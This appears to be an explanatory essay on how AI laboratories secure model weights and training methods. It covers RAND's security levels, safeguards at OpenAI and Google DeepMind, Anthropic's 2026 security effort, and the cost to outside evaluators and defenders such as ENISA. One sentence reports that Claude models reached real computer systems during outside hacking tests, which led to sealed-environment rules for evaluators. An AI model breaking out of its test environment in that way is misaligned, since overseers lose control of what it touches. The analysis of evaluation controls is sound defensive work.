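OpenAI's most visible safeguard restricts which abilities customers can use. In September 2026 it announced that its Astra model would soon be widely available and said the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking. At first, only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That limit would not stop someone who stole the model's weights. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly said they had tightened security around their most capable models, but neither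 explained how.

Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale more directly than either. Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended about level 2 for models that could give attackers substantial help with hacking, and about level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These were recommendations rather than promises, and they may not describe what Google does now.

Most public knowledge about how well these measures work comes from the laboratories. Outside assessors have published much more about how models behave than about whether anyone could steal them. Convincing evidence would come from hiring skilled outsiders to attempt a theft, then publishing which of RAND's levels the defence reached while keeping the details private.

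### Weights first or methods first

RAND chose to study weights because they are the product of everything that makes a model expensive, including the data, the chips and the improvements in training. A thief who has the weights doesn't have to assemble all of that, and needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and a running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens. At those prices, a thief could have produced more than 15 trillion tokens of output for what the training cost.

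RAND also thought weights were easier to protect than the architecture or most training methods. Weights are large, and most people who use a model never need to read them. Many researchers and engineers have to know the architecture, however, and one of them could leak it from memory. The same is true of most training methods.

One argument for protecting training methods before model weights is that weights lose their value quickly. Open models are only months behind, so a stolen model soon gives its holder little that others cannot download, but a better training method helps with every later model. Suppose that a secret method halves the number of chips needed to train a model, and that a rival would have taken two years to discover it. A rival who stole it could train twice as much with the same chips for two years, while open models would match any stolen weights within months. A government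 that already has many chips could therefore gain more from stealing the method than the weights.

But two years is probably too long for most methods. The leading Chinese laboratories publish models only a few months behind the best American ones. Distillation may explain part of this, but the Chinese laboratories could hardly stay so close if they lacked important methods for years. Staff also move between laboratories and take what they know with them.

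Hiding each team's methods from the others would also slow a laboratory's progress, because researchers improve each other's ideas by talking about them. Protecting weights does not have this drawback. It makes more sense to restrict a few unusually valuable methods to small groups and accept that most of the others will spread. Laboratories should therefore usually protect weights first, but a method that gave its owner a lead of a year or more would deserve the same protection.

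### What tighter security costs

In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. By early summer most teams had met the targets required to return to their usual work. If the engineers spent two to three months on it, they contributed 25 to 38 person-years, not counting the researchers' time or the delay to products. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it.

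A company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford to meet RAND's highest security levels, but smaller developers may not be able to. Requiring every developer to meet them could leave only a few companies able to train advanced models.

Outside scrutiny suffers more easily. Evaluators need models with some safeguards removed, because otherwise they would be testing the safeguards. Having access to such models makes evaluators valuable targets and possible sources of leaks. In the summer of 2026, after Claude models reached real computer systems during outside tests, Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations of its unreleased models. It later resumed them for evaluators who agreed to a set of practices. By default, they must run tests in a sealed environment without internet access, keep the keys to the model outside that environment, and watch each test as it runs. These rules would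 also have reduced the danger of a leak. Large evaluators can follow them, but a university group with a small budget might have to give up such work.

Restrictions can shut out defenders too. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US export order in June 2026 cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, from Anthropic's Mythos models, while some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version. ENISA, which helps protect 27 countries, lost a tool for finding software weaknesses. Two months later, a writer at ai.rud.is judged GLM-5.3, which attackers can download, to be as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, denying defenders access to Mythos does very little to keep its capabilities from attackers.

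A laboratory can avoid some of these losses by letting people use or inspect something without giving them a copy. ENISA could use a model that stays on Anthropic's servers to search for flaws, and Anthropic could end that access within minutes. An assessor could read the blacked-out caveats at the company's offices and publish a judgement without repeating them. Both arrangements carry risk, as the forum's two weeks with Mythos Preview showed, but a mistake would be much easier to correct than the loss of the weights.
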